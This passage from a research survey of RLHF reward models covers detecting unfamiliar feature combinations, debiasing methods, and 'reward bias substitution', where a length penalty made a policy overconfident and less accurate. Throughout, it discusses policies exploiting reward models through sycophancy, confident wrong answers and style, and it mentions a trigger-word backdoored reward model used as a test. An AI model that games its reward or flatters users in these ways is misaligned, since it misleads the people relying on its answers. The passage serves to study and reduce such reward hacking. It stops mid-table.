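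The model's uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on the preference data used to train it, and its accuracy on both benchmarks tended to fall as its uncertainty rose. This is good evidence that the uncertainty measure can identify likely mistakes. But the benchmarks differ from the training data in many ways, so the higher uncertainty doesn't show that the measure responds to new combinations of familiar features.

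Whether a model can recognise a new combination depends on salience, the share of the representation that encodes each single feature. Suppose a Gaussian process starts with an uncertainty of 1 about every cell, then learns the exact values of the three known cells. At a salience of 0.5, nothing in the representation encodes the pair, and the uncertainty about the missing cell falls to 0. At a salience of 0.4, part of the representation encodes the pair, and the uncertainty falls only to 0.73. Encoding the whole combination causes the memorisation leak discussed earlier, but it also lets the model detect that the combination is new.

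Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to keep the information that predicts preferences and discard the rest. They then measure how far each response lies from the responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together. The method flags any response beyond the distance that only 1% of the original responses would exceed if they followed a normal distribution.

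In the half-and-half data at the start of this section, confidence and wrongness have a perfect negative correlation. If noise in the representation weakens this to −0.9, a familiar answer has a squared distance of about 1 and a confident wrong answer has a squared distance of 20. The threshold for two features is 9.2, so the method flags the confident wrong answer.

If the familiar answers also include hedged right ones, and all three kinds are equally common, the correlation is only −0.5. The familiar answers then have a squared distance of 2 and the confident wrong answer has one of 8. This is just below the threshold, so the method does not flag the confident wrong answer, even though the combination is still absent from the familiar answers.

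Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that responses GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model consistently appeared as outliers. These were again general changes in the policy's behaviour. The policy's original responses may also include confident wrong answers that the preference data lack, in which case such answers would not appear as outliers.

### Detectors built on sparse autoencoders

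A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope each number corresponds to a separate concept. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used these numbers to detect changes in wording that reverse a reward model's preference.

GPT-4o rewrote the words that most affected each score, keeping the meaning, until the reward model preferred the wrong answer. This test is much harsher than the ordinary paraphrasing in Personalized RewardBench, which barely affected accuracy. The researchers then trained a small classifier to distinguish the altered pairs from the originals. On a dataset about harmless behaviour, the classifier was 92% to 95% accurate across four reward models when it used the sparse autoencoder, and 51% to 56% accurate when it used the raw internal activity.

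The other tests added reassuring or cautionary phrases, or used a reward model deliberately trained to respond to a trigger word. None tested a held-out combination of familiar features. The classifier also learned from examples of the changes it had to detect. A similar detector for confident wrong answers would need examples of such answers, which developers could instead label and use to retrain the reward model.

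False alarms could also be a problem in deployment. If a detector correctly classifies 94% of altered inputs and 94% of normal ones, and 1% of inputs are altered, only about 14% of its alarms will be real.

Detecting an error was much easier than correcting it. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was 94.6% accurate on paraphrases in the harmlessness dataset. A learned correction to the scores restored the right preference in only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs, but in 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases.

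### Model splintering and diverse classifiers

The methods above look for signs that an input is unusual, while Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, starts from the labels. In his account, a label is often based on several features that always occur together in training, and "model splintering" happens when those features stop occurring together. He uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending the original concept to the new situation.

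In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A system rewarded for "happy" pictures could learn to use either the face or the text. If it later becomes able to change the text, it can put "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling person. Armstrong proposes that the system generate both interpretations of its reward once the face and the text no longer match, so that it or its developers can choose between them.

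*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a practical method for classifiers. If the labelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, a classifier could score perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background. The method trains one network with two outputs, called heads, which must both classify the labelled photographs correctly. It also trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled photographs that include cows on sand.

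Lee and colleagues train the heads to minimise mutual information, a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other. Training them to disagree would be insufficient, because one head could output the opposite of the other while still relying on the same feature. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, a head that uses the animal and one that uses the background agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero. Two heads that always give opposite answers have a mutual information of one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no prediction.

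A person then labels the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the head that gets more of them right. One labelled photograph, such as a cow in a desert, could be enough to choose between the heads.

Some tests involved combinations that were absent from the labelled data. In one, the labelled points came from two opposite quarters of a plane, so both values of each feature appeared, but two of the four combinations were missing. The two heads first learned to fit the labelled points, then came to rely on different features. In harder tasks where the labels were completely correlated with a misleading feature, the method did better with four new labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

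This is this section's most direct evidence about new combinations, but it comes from classifiers. A similar method for reward models could train one head to predict preferences from correctness and another to predict them from length. If the two heads ranked a short correct answer and a long wrong one differently, the system could refer the pair to a person. The policy's current outputs could serve as the unlabelled data, provided they included such answers.

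The main objection is that the system must already represent the right features. The heads in *Diversify and Disambiguate* share most of their network. If the shared part can't distinguish cows from camels, neither head can learn to classify by animal, and a person can only choose the better of two bad classifiers. KataGo may have had this problem with cyclic groups. In the confident-and-wrong example, one head would have to represent how confidence and correctness interact, because neither feature alone gives the right score.

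A system can also represent too many features. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows two stacked digits, either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a system could also use any curve in either digit as a feature. He found that the unlabelled data determined which features the system separated. Images with a zero above a one led it to separate the top from the bottom, while images that mixed the left and right halves of digits would lead to a different split. The method therefore depends on having unlabelled examples of the combinations that matter.

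### What to do after an alarm

When a detector flags an unfamiliar combination, the system can lower the score, ignore it, or request a label. These options affect training differently. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. It makes responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

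Suppose a group contains one answer of each kind from the confident-and-wrong example. The confident wrong answer has a true value of −3, but the reward model scores it at 1. The table gives each answer's difference from the group average and omits a rescaling step.

| Answer | No response to the alarm | Score lowered by 2 | Abstention | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident right | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +2 |
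| Hedged right | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Hedged wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Confident wrong | 0 | −1.5 | not used | −3 |

Without a correction, the overrated answer also raises the group average, so the correct but hedged answer is not reinforced. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives this as a reason to include uncertainty in GRPO.

Lowering the score takes little computation and discourages the policy from exploiting the error. But it also penalises good answers that are merely unfamiliar, as pessimism does in offline reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues penalise distant responses during training and track the share of responses that their method flags. Developers can stop training if that share rises well above the 1% expected by chance.

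Abstention avoids penalising good new combinations, but it doesn't teach the policy to avoid bad ones. In best-of-N sampling, the system could discard flagged answers and choose among the rest, but it would need a fallback if every answer were flagged.

Of the three responses, only getting a correct label adds the missing information, and it can also improve later scores. In the earlier Bayesian example, 15 comparisons between a confident wrong answer and a hedged right one would reduce the uncertainty from about 1.0 to 0.25. But labels are expensive, so the system has to choose which cases to send for labelling.

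Xu and colleagues send uncertain pairs to a stronger language model instead of a person. They report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scores 78.9% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, far above the best reward model in the original 2024 tests. For the same number of requests, sending the most uncertain pairs improved accuracy more than sending random ones and led to better policies. However, a language model used as a judge can also have gaps, some of which the reward model may share.

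The choice of uncertainty measure makes a large difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested ways of deciding when a language-model judge should defer to a more reliable evaluator. On 500 prompts, choosing cases by the gap between the judge's scores achieved 5% of the possible improvement, while choosing those where the judge gave the widest confidence intervals achieved 26%. The researchers explain that a judge's uncertainty may partly indicate whether it is right but reveal little about how much a correction would help. They also call random selection a strong baseline.

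A score gap would also be a poor guide to which pair of answers to ask about in the confident-and-wrong example. The reward model scores a confident answer 1 point above a hedged one whether the answers are right or wrong, but that ranking is correct only when they are right.

Asking a person also works only if the person can judge the answer. Almost anyone can identify a cow in a desert, but an annotator who misses a mistake in a confidently worded medical answer may supply a label that reinforces the mistake.

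## Does removing known biases from a reward model help?

Developers often know some of the features that a reward model scores too highly, such as length or agreement with the user. They can try to remove such a feature's effect on the scores before they use the scores to train a policy. Most of the methods below reduce the bias they target, but the policy doesn't always improve.

### Adding the missing pairs

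The most direct method is counterfactual augmentation, which adds preference pairs for combinations of features missing from the data. To fill the empty cell in the earlier grid of polish and correctness, the developer has a language model polish plain wrong answers without correcting their mistakes. Each polished wrong answer then goes into two new pairs. One labels it worse than a plain right answer, and the other labels it equal to its plain original.

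The Bradley-Terry formula can treat a tie as half a win for each side. The penalty is then lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1 point. Training therefore pulls the scores together, and the model learns that polish adds nothing to a wrong answer. *Patterning in Practice* describes a 2026 proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model, adding such ties makes preference training less vulnerable to spurious features without harming what it learns about real quality.

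A tie is correct only if the feature is worthless. In the confident-and-wrong example, a tie between a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one would teach the model something false, since people prefer the hedged one 95% of the time. The developer needs real labels for such pairs, which would supply the interaction of −4 that the other three cells could not determine. No other method in this section adds such information.

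Good counterfactual pairs are hard to make, though. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that nobody can easily produce the length-50 counterpart of a length-100 response. A language model asked to polish a wrong answer may also correct the mistake, much as GPT-4o corrected typos in the RATE experiments. If one language model writes all the polished wrong answers, the reward model could learn to penalize that model's habits of phrasing instead of the mistakes.

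There is little evidence on how well augmentation works for new combinations. According to *Patterning in Practice*, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) generated counterfactual pairs without naming the spurious feature in advance, but did not test the resulting reward models on RM-Bench.

### Penalising dependence on a feature

Wang and colleagues want a reward model whose score for a response would stay the same if only the spurious feature had been different. They can't check this without counterfactual responses, so they enforce a weaker condition that follows from it under their assumptions: the scores should have the same distribution whatever the value of the feature. For length, they sort responses into bins from short to long. Training then minimises

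preference loss + λ × (sum of the differences between bins)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference between two bins is their maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions of scores and not just the averages.

One version of this "causal reward model" compares all the responses in each bin. A "conditional" version compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses and rejected ones only with rejected ones.

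The choice between an unconditional and a conditional penalty matters when the spurious feature is correlated with quality. Suppose right answers are worth 1, wrong ones are worth −1, polish is worth nothing, and the three known cells of the earlier grid are equally common. Polished answers are then all worth 1, while plain ones average 0. The unconditional penalty would therefore push a perfect reward model away from the correct scores. If every pair contains one right and one wrong answer, the preferred answers are all worth 1, polished or not, so the conditional penalty would not penalize the perfect model.

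This may explain the results on sycophancy. Wang and colleagues put the phrase "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response in 80% of pairs and before the rejected one in the other 20%. They trained policies with PPO, sampled 50 answers to each test prompt, and measured the share of prompts on which all 50 answers contained the phrase. The share was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. This measure can understate how often a policy uses the phrase, because a policy that used it in 49 of 50 answers to every prompt would score zero.

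Their experiment with restaurant reviews came closer to testing a combination missing from the training data. They filtered the data so that every positive review was about food, then trained a policy to label reviews as positive or negative. The policy correctly labelled 78.8% of reviews that were not about food when trained with an ordinary reward model, and 97.8% when trained with the conditional penalty. These figures include negative reviews, which the training data did cover, but the gain is still encouraging. It also depended on the correct assumption that a review's topic doesn't change what counts as praise.

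On film reviews, the conditional penalty again reduced the bias, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the relevant concept fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional penalty instead raised this accuracy to 88.0% but reduced the bias less, so neither version is a safe default.

### Splitting the representation

A penalty requires naming the feature to penalize. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which aims to remove biases without naming them. It converts the language model's internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward score from only the part meant to be relevant.

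Several training terms control what information goes into the relevant and irrelevant parts. One limits how much information the relevant part can keep. Another requires a small network to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so information left out of the relevant part has to go into the irrelevant one. A third trains an adversary network to predict people's preferences from the irrelevant part. The adversary's training signal reaches the rest of the model with its sign reversed, so the model learns to make that prediction fail.

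CausalRM was modestly more accurate than a standard reward model on preference pairs, and policies trained against it with PPO improved more. The first four rows of the table show the reward model's accuracy as a percentage, and the last two show the policy's.

| Test | Standard | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar datasets | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics, new datasets | 83.0 | 85.6 |
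| Dialogue, familiar datasets | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue, new datasets | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Policy on familiar mathematics | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Policy on new mathematics | 83.1 | 89.6 |

The comparison also included Miao and colleagues' information-limiting reward model, discussed in the previous section as a detector. Reinforcement learning against it lowered a policy's score on the familiar mathematics from 66.9% to 48.0%. Keeping only the information that predicts preferences is evidently not enough by itself.

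Yang and colleagues also added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the dialogue data. On familiar datasets, this lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

Although the method is described as "causal", it can't guarantee that it separates causal features from spurious ones. Training sorts information by whether it predicts the recorded preferences, and a spurious feature may predict them very well. If every polished answer in the data is right, the adversary pushes the model to remove polish from the irrelevant part. The limit on information might then discard polish as redundant, but if polish is easier to extract than correctness, it might keep polish and discard correctness.

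The test with the added phrase doesn't settle this, because a fifth of the rejected responses also included the phrase. The data therefore contained evidence that the phrase was unreliable, as did the data in the "Yes, you are right." experiment. A reward model trained on data with an empty cell has no such evidence.

### Projecting a direction out of the finished model

Fein and colleagues edit a reward model after training. To find the direction that represents hesitation, they give the model the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They record h, the list of numbers in the model's last layer at the final token, and average it over each group. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, is the direction p. Every new response then has its h replaced by

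h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets how much of that to remove. If h is (5, 0) and p is (0.6, 0.8), then p·h is 3, and with α = 1 the result is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component in the direction p. This is called null-space projection. To remove several biases at once, the researchers first make the directions perpendicular to each other.

This method reduced biases related to length, hesitation and the position of an answer, although position bias shrank significantly in only three of the five reward models. Sycophancy was resistant to the method, and the researchers also class the preference for particular language models' writing styles as resistant.

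For length, the edit worked in both directions. It cut the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, the old reward model that favours long answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which gives lower scores to padded correct answers, it raised the correlation slightly, as intended, from 0.27 to 0.31. When the five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing the three tractable biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

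The result on hesitation is the most interesting for novel combinations. After the edit, every model still scored direct answers higher on questions it could rank correctly, but scored hesitant answers higher on questions it got wrong. This is close to the interaction people want. The projection can't have created it, because when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, the projection just subtracts a fixed multiple of p·h. If directness adds 3 points to a right answer and 1 point to a wrong one, subtracting 2 points for directness leaves +1 and −1. The preference for directness then depends on whether the answer is right, which the larger bonus had hidden.

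But if the model had only added up the features, directness would have added 1 point in both cases. Subtracting a constant from both could give 0 and 0, or −1 and −1, but never the +1 and −3 of the confident-and-wrong example. Projection can uncover an interaction that the model has learned, but it can't add one that was missing from the data.

The same limit applies to sycophancy. A reward model should reward agreement with the user only when the user is right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other trade-offs. This is expected if the direction represents agreement itself, whether or not the user is right.

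The strength of the edit also needs tuning. In the researchers' test of stated confidence, the full-strength edit raised the correlation with the reward model's ability to answer the question from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35.

### Reweighting the training data

In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* instead kept the existing preference pairs and changed how much each one counts. The method has four steps.

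1. Train a reward model normally. Here it was the Gemma 2 9B model from the earlier RM-Bench table, trained on 74,508 pairs.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of its weights that still fit the training data well. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. If the versions that do better on a given pair also tend to do better on hard comparisons, extra weight on that pair should help with hard comparisons. The size of this predicted effect is the pair's susceptibility.
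3. Choose a target, and calculate the smallest change in the weights of the pairs that should achieve it. The main target was to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on normal and hard ones.
4. Retrain the reward model on the reweighted pairs. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

Making a model worse at easy comparisons sounds perverse, but a bias towards style helps it pass them.

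| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| One target for all subjects | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Separate targets by subject | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With a single target, accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on easy ones fell by 14.0. The model relied less on style but was no better at identifying correct answers. In code, where the original model could barely distinguish working programs from broken ones, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 29.1% to 29.4%.

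The single target also unexpectedly reduced accuracy on easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for requests that sound alarming but are harmless. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal lost to an answer at least twice as long. Those pairs favour long answers, but they also show that needless refusals are bad, and the method had cut their average weight to 0.27. Restoring their weight to 1 reversed about two-thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on hard comparisons.

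Setting separate targets for each subject avoided most of this damage without any such repair, at a cost of 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

The weights calculated for the 9B model also worked on other Gemma 2 models, raising accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 points for the 27B model. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points. Reusing the weights avoids recalculating the susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end GPUs.

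The researchers used RM-Bench for both the target and the main test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings, so neither benchmark is an independent check. Reweighting also can't help with an empty cell, because there are no pairs to reweight.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Most of these results concern the reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model to see what a simple length penalty does after optimisation. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response, and ran GRPO four times at each of three values of λ.

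| | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

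Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where the correction suppresses one spurious feature and optimisation moves to another that is correlated with it. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to favour answers that sound confident. This explains the rise in confidence well, but the 15-point fall in accuracy less well, since shorter answers also leave less room to recall and check facts. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the effect may differ in size in larger systems.

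Length is also correlated with sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty might therefore favour agreement, although the policy's sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

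### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of a correction by comparing a policy optimised against the original reward model with one optimised against the corrected version. The classification depends on whether true quality changes and whether the average level of any other spurious feature changes.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
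|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty was a harmful substitution. A developer can overcorrect by subtracting too much, or by correcting for a feature that was partly useful, as length is when a question needs a full explanation. The same correction can also fall into different categories depending on which examples the developer used to measure the bias, and the paper gives such cases a separate label.

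Under these definitions, any change in another spurious feature counts as contamination, even an improvement, so a length correction that also made the policy less overconfident would be a contaminated success.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Developers usually check a correction on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses. The optimised policy produces a different set, the policy-induced distribution. A standard correction measures how strongly the score depends on length in the audit distribution, then subtracts that amount:

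corrected score = original score − g × length

The term g is the weight on length in the best linear approximation to the score. On the audit distribution, correcting the score sets this weight to zero and leaves the weights on other features unchanged. A check for length bias on the same data will therefore pass by construction, regardless of how the correction affects the policy.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to a reward model can lead to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending only on the policy from which training starts. The reward model, the true reward, the audit distribution and the strength of optimisation are the same in all four cases. Any score calculated from the audit distribution must therefore also be the same, including accuracy, win rates and any combination of such scores, even if the developer knows the true quality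 of every response in the audit set.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model adds up accuracy, length and confidence with equal weight, while people care only about accuracy. Each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the KL penalty has β = 1. Optimisation then raises each feature's average by its covariance with the total score in the starting policy. Removing length from the score therefore subtracts accuracy's covariance with length from average accuracy, and confidence's covariance with length from average confidence. Let each covariance be 0.3, −0.3 or 0.

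| Longer answers from the starting policy are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, equally confident | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| Less accurate, less confident | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| More accurate, less confident | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| More accurate, equally confident | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The result of the GRPO experiment looks like the third row.

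The theorem proves that audit scores can't always distinguish between these outcomes, but it doesn't establish how often a good audit score is misleading in practice. In this example, a developer could predict the outcome by measuring the covariances in the starting policy's own answers. Public benchmarks can't be used to measure these covariances because other models wrote their responses.

Even with a fixed starting policy, reward models with the same accuracy can affect training differently. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. But doubling the scores has the same effect on training as halving β, which can make an overrated kind of response far more common. Corrections usually change the scale of the scores, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy won't show this change.

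### What would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome with additional measurements from the two optimised policies, one trained against the original reward model and one against the corrected version. The required measurements are the true quality of each policy's responses and the average level of every spurious feature. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes.

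The condition is hard to meet. If developers could easily measure true quality, they would hardly need a reward model, and nobody has a complete list of spurious features. The researchers acknowledge that a pass would certify only "no substitution within the measured panel".

A policy might also become more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right, while its average confidence stays the same. Measuring only the average would miss this change, which is a serious problem for novel combinations. To detect it, developers would need to measure confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

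Developers should run best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model, starting from at least two policies from different families. They should report at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, as well as how much the correction changed the scale of the scores.

### What 30 published methods reported

None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with this evidence. For five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. For another 12, the studies measured an optimised policy and found an improvement, but did not report the changes in other spurious features that this evidence requires. Studies of the remaining 13 did not measure the true quality of an optimised policy. Many of the 30 methods may well have worked, but their published tests can't rule out substitution.

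The evidence on two of the five methods comes from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. The first, a projection method that several of them had developed, still improved true quality for four of the five reward models they tried. The second, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward.

On AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts, that calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure pools responses to different prompts, while best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after calibration, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Compared with the uncalibrated models, win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others.

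### The case for removing biases anyway

These methods do reduce the errors they target, and testing the optimised policy can reveal whether another error has grown. Lamparth and colleagues discovered the overconfidence this way, and a developer who saw their results could weaken the length penalty or change its form. The impossibility theorem is no reason to leave a known bias in place, though it is a good reason not to declare success from a benchmark score.

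The reply is weaker when nobody measures the new error. A developer who notices the overconfidence may add a penalty for stated confidence, which could shift the policy towards a third feature, such as flattery. Each round needs another training run and another set of tests, and those tests only cover the features on the developer's list.

Filling cells has a similar limit, though it can also improve scores for combinations beyond those filled. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, a model that learns the penalty for confident wrong answers on a few subjects can apply it to others. If the data vary in 20 yes-or-no features, a quarter of all possible combinations are both confident and wrong, so a few well-chosen examples could improve many scores.

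But 20 features form 190 pairs, each of which may interact, and those examples cover only one pair. The model can't learn from them whether a warm tone makes a refusal better or worse, or whether bullet points help a reader in distress. The transfer to other subjects also fails if the penalty depends on the subject. These predictions come from a theory of kernel models. None of the experiments above added some missing feature combinations to a language reward model's training data and then measured its accuracy on combinations that were still missing.

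## Which other training methods improve judgement of new combinations?

In most methods for correcting a bias, a developer first identifies the bias. Other training methods aim to make a reward model more reliable on unfamiliar answers in general. But if the preference data lack a combination of features, these methods still need information about it from elsewhere, such as the language model's pretraining or new labels.

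### Keeping the ability to generate text

The scoring layer of a reward model usually replaces the language model's text-generating layer and starts with random weights. Training it can distort the features the model learned in pretraining.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep both layers. The new layer learns to score responses while the old one continues to practise generating text, and both use the same internal representation. Training minimises

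(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

where α sets how much the text generation counts. The researchers tried three text-generation losses. The simplest, which only makes the preferred response more probable, was the cheapest and gave the most stable results. They derived the losses by imagining a reward model that trains against a policy trying to exploit it. The practical method relaxes part of that derivation, so the theory motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

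The reward models were built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on two other datasets. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Same dataset | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model, new scoring layer | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
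| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With text-generation loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| With text-generation loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 pairs, the method gained 1.1 points on the familiar dataset and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Freezing the language model preserved its pretrained features completely but gave the worst results, so a reward model has to adapt those features as well as preserve them.

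The advantage persisted under optimisation. Yang and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to choose the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the chosen responses with a separate gold reward model. The average gold score rose by 1.5 with the text-generation loss and by 0.5 without it. When they trained policies with PPO, gold scores soon began to fall with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the new method.

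These tests changed the prompts and responses in many ways at once, so they measure a general shift. Results on RM-Bench are less encouraging about recombination. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) lists a public reward model of this type, built on Llama 3 8B, at 82.2% on easy comparisons and 48.4% on hard ones. The model therefore still tends to prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one. But without an ordinary reward model trained on the same data for comparison, we can't tell whether the text-generation loss reduced that tendency.

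### Separating the response from the prompt

A reward model can often fit its preference pairs while making little use of the prompt. Suppose some training prompts ask for an explanation, and the more detailed answer always wins. Others ask for a one-line answer, and both responses are always short. A model that rewards detail whatever the prompt fits the first group and does no worse on the second. It then overrates a detailed answer to a request for one line, which is a new combination of a familiar request and a familiar style.

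*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a reward model's score into a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related reward, which depends on the prompt and response together.

A simplified way to split a reward model's preference is to average it over prompts, so that the average is the prompt-free part and the remainder is the prompt-related part. Suppose the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and detail is worth +2 when the user wants an explanation and −2 when the user wants one line. The average effect of detail is 0, so a good reward model's preference for detail is entirely prompt-related. A model that adds 2 points for detail under both prompts has only a prompt-free preference. Mao and colleagues instead separate the parts using information theory, without training any extra models.

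Mao and colleagues' training method then prioritises preference pairs according to their prompt-free rewards. They report that the two parts of the reward behaved as intended in toy examples, and that the method improved both alignment and generalisation in standard evaluations. Their conference slides use a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, to show how the response can dominate the score.

Any interaction between prompt and response would appear in the prompt-related reward, so the method targets a relevant kind of error. But prioritising existing pairs can't teach the model how people judge combinations that are missing from the data. If the data include a few requests for one line where a short answer beat a long one, the method could help the model learn more from them. The split is also coarse, because the prompt-related part mixes correctness, which depends on the question, with every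 other effect that involves the prompt.

### Scoring features separately and adding them up

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) replaces one overall judgement with a set of simpler ones. A prompted language model rates each response on 13 features, including factuality, readability, level of detail and bias. Logistic regression learns a weight for each feature from preference pairs, and the final score is the weighted sum of the ratings.

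The language model that rates the features doesn't train on the preference data, so a gap in those data can't distort its ratings. Only the few weights on the features depend on the preference pairs. When Go and colleagues trained two such models on separate sets of 10,000 pairs, the models gave similar scores even to responses that one of them had scored highest out of 256. Ordinary reward models disagreed much more. In a test with a gold reward model, the compositional models also took longer to show signs of overoptimisation.

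The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 16 responses, and asked Claude 2 to compare the choice with a random response from the same set.

| Reward model | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, built on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Compositional, with ratings from Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Compositional, with ratings from GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |

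On SHP, the difference between the first two rows is well within the margin of error. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial. None of these tests withheld a chosen combination of features.

A weighted sum has a more basic limitation because it gives confidence the same weight whether an answer is right or wrong, even when the training data contain every combination. Suppose each preference pair compares a confident answer with a hedged one, and both answers are right in half the pairs and wrong in the other half. With the values from the earlier confident-and-wrong example, people choose the confident answer 73% of the time when both are right and 5% of the time when both are wrong, or 39% of the time overall.

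Correctness is equal within each pair, so logistic regression can only adjust the weight on confidence. The best weight predicts 39%, so it equals ln(0.39/0.61), or about −0.45.

| Pair | People choose the confident answer | Weighted sum | With an interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 73% | 39% | 73% |
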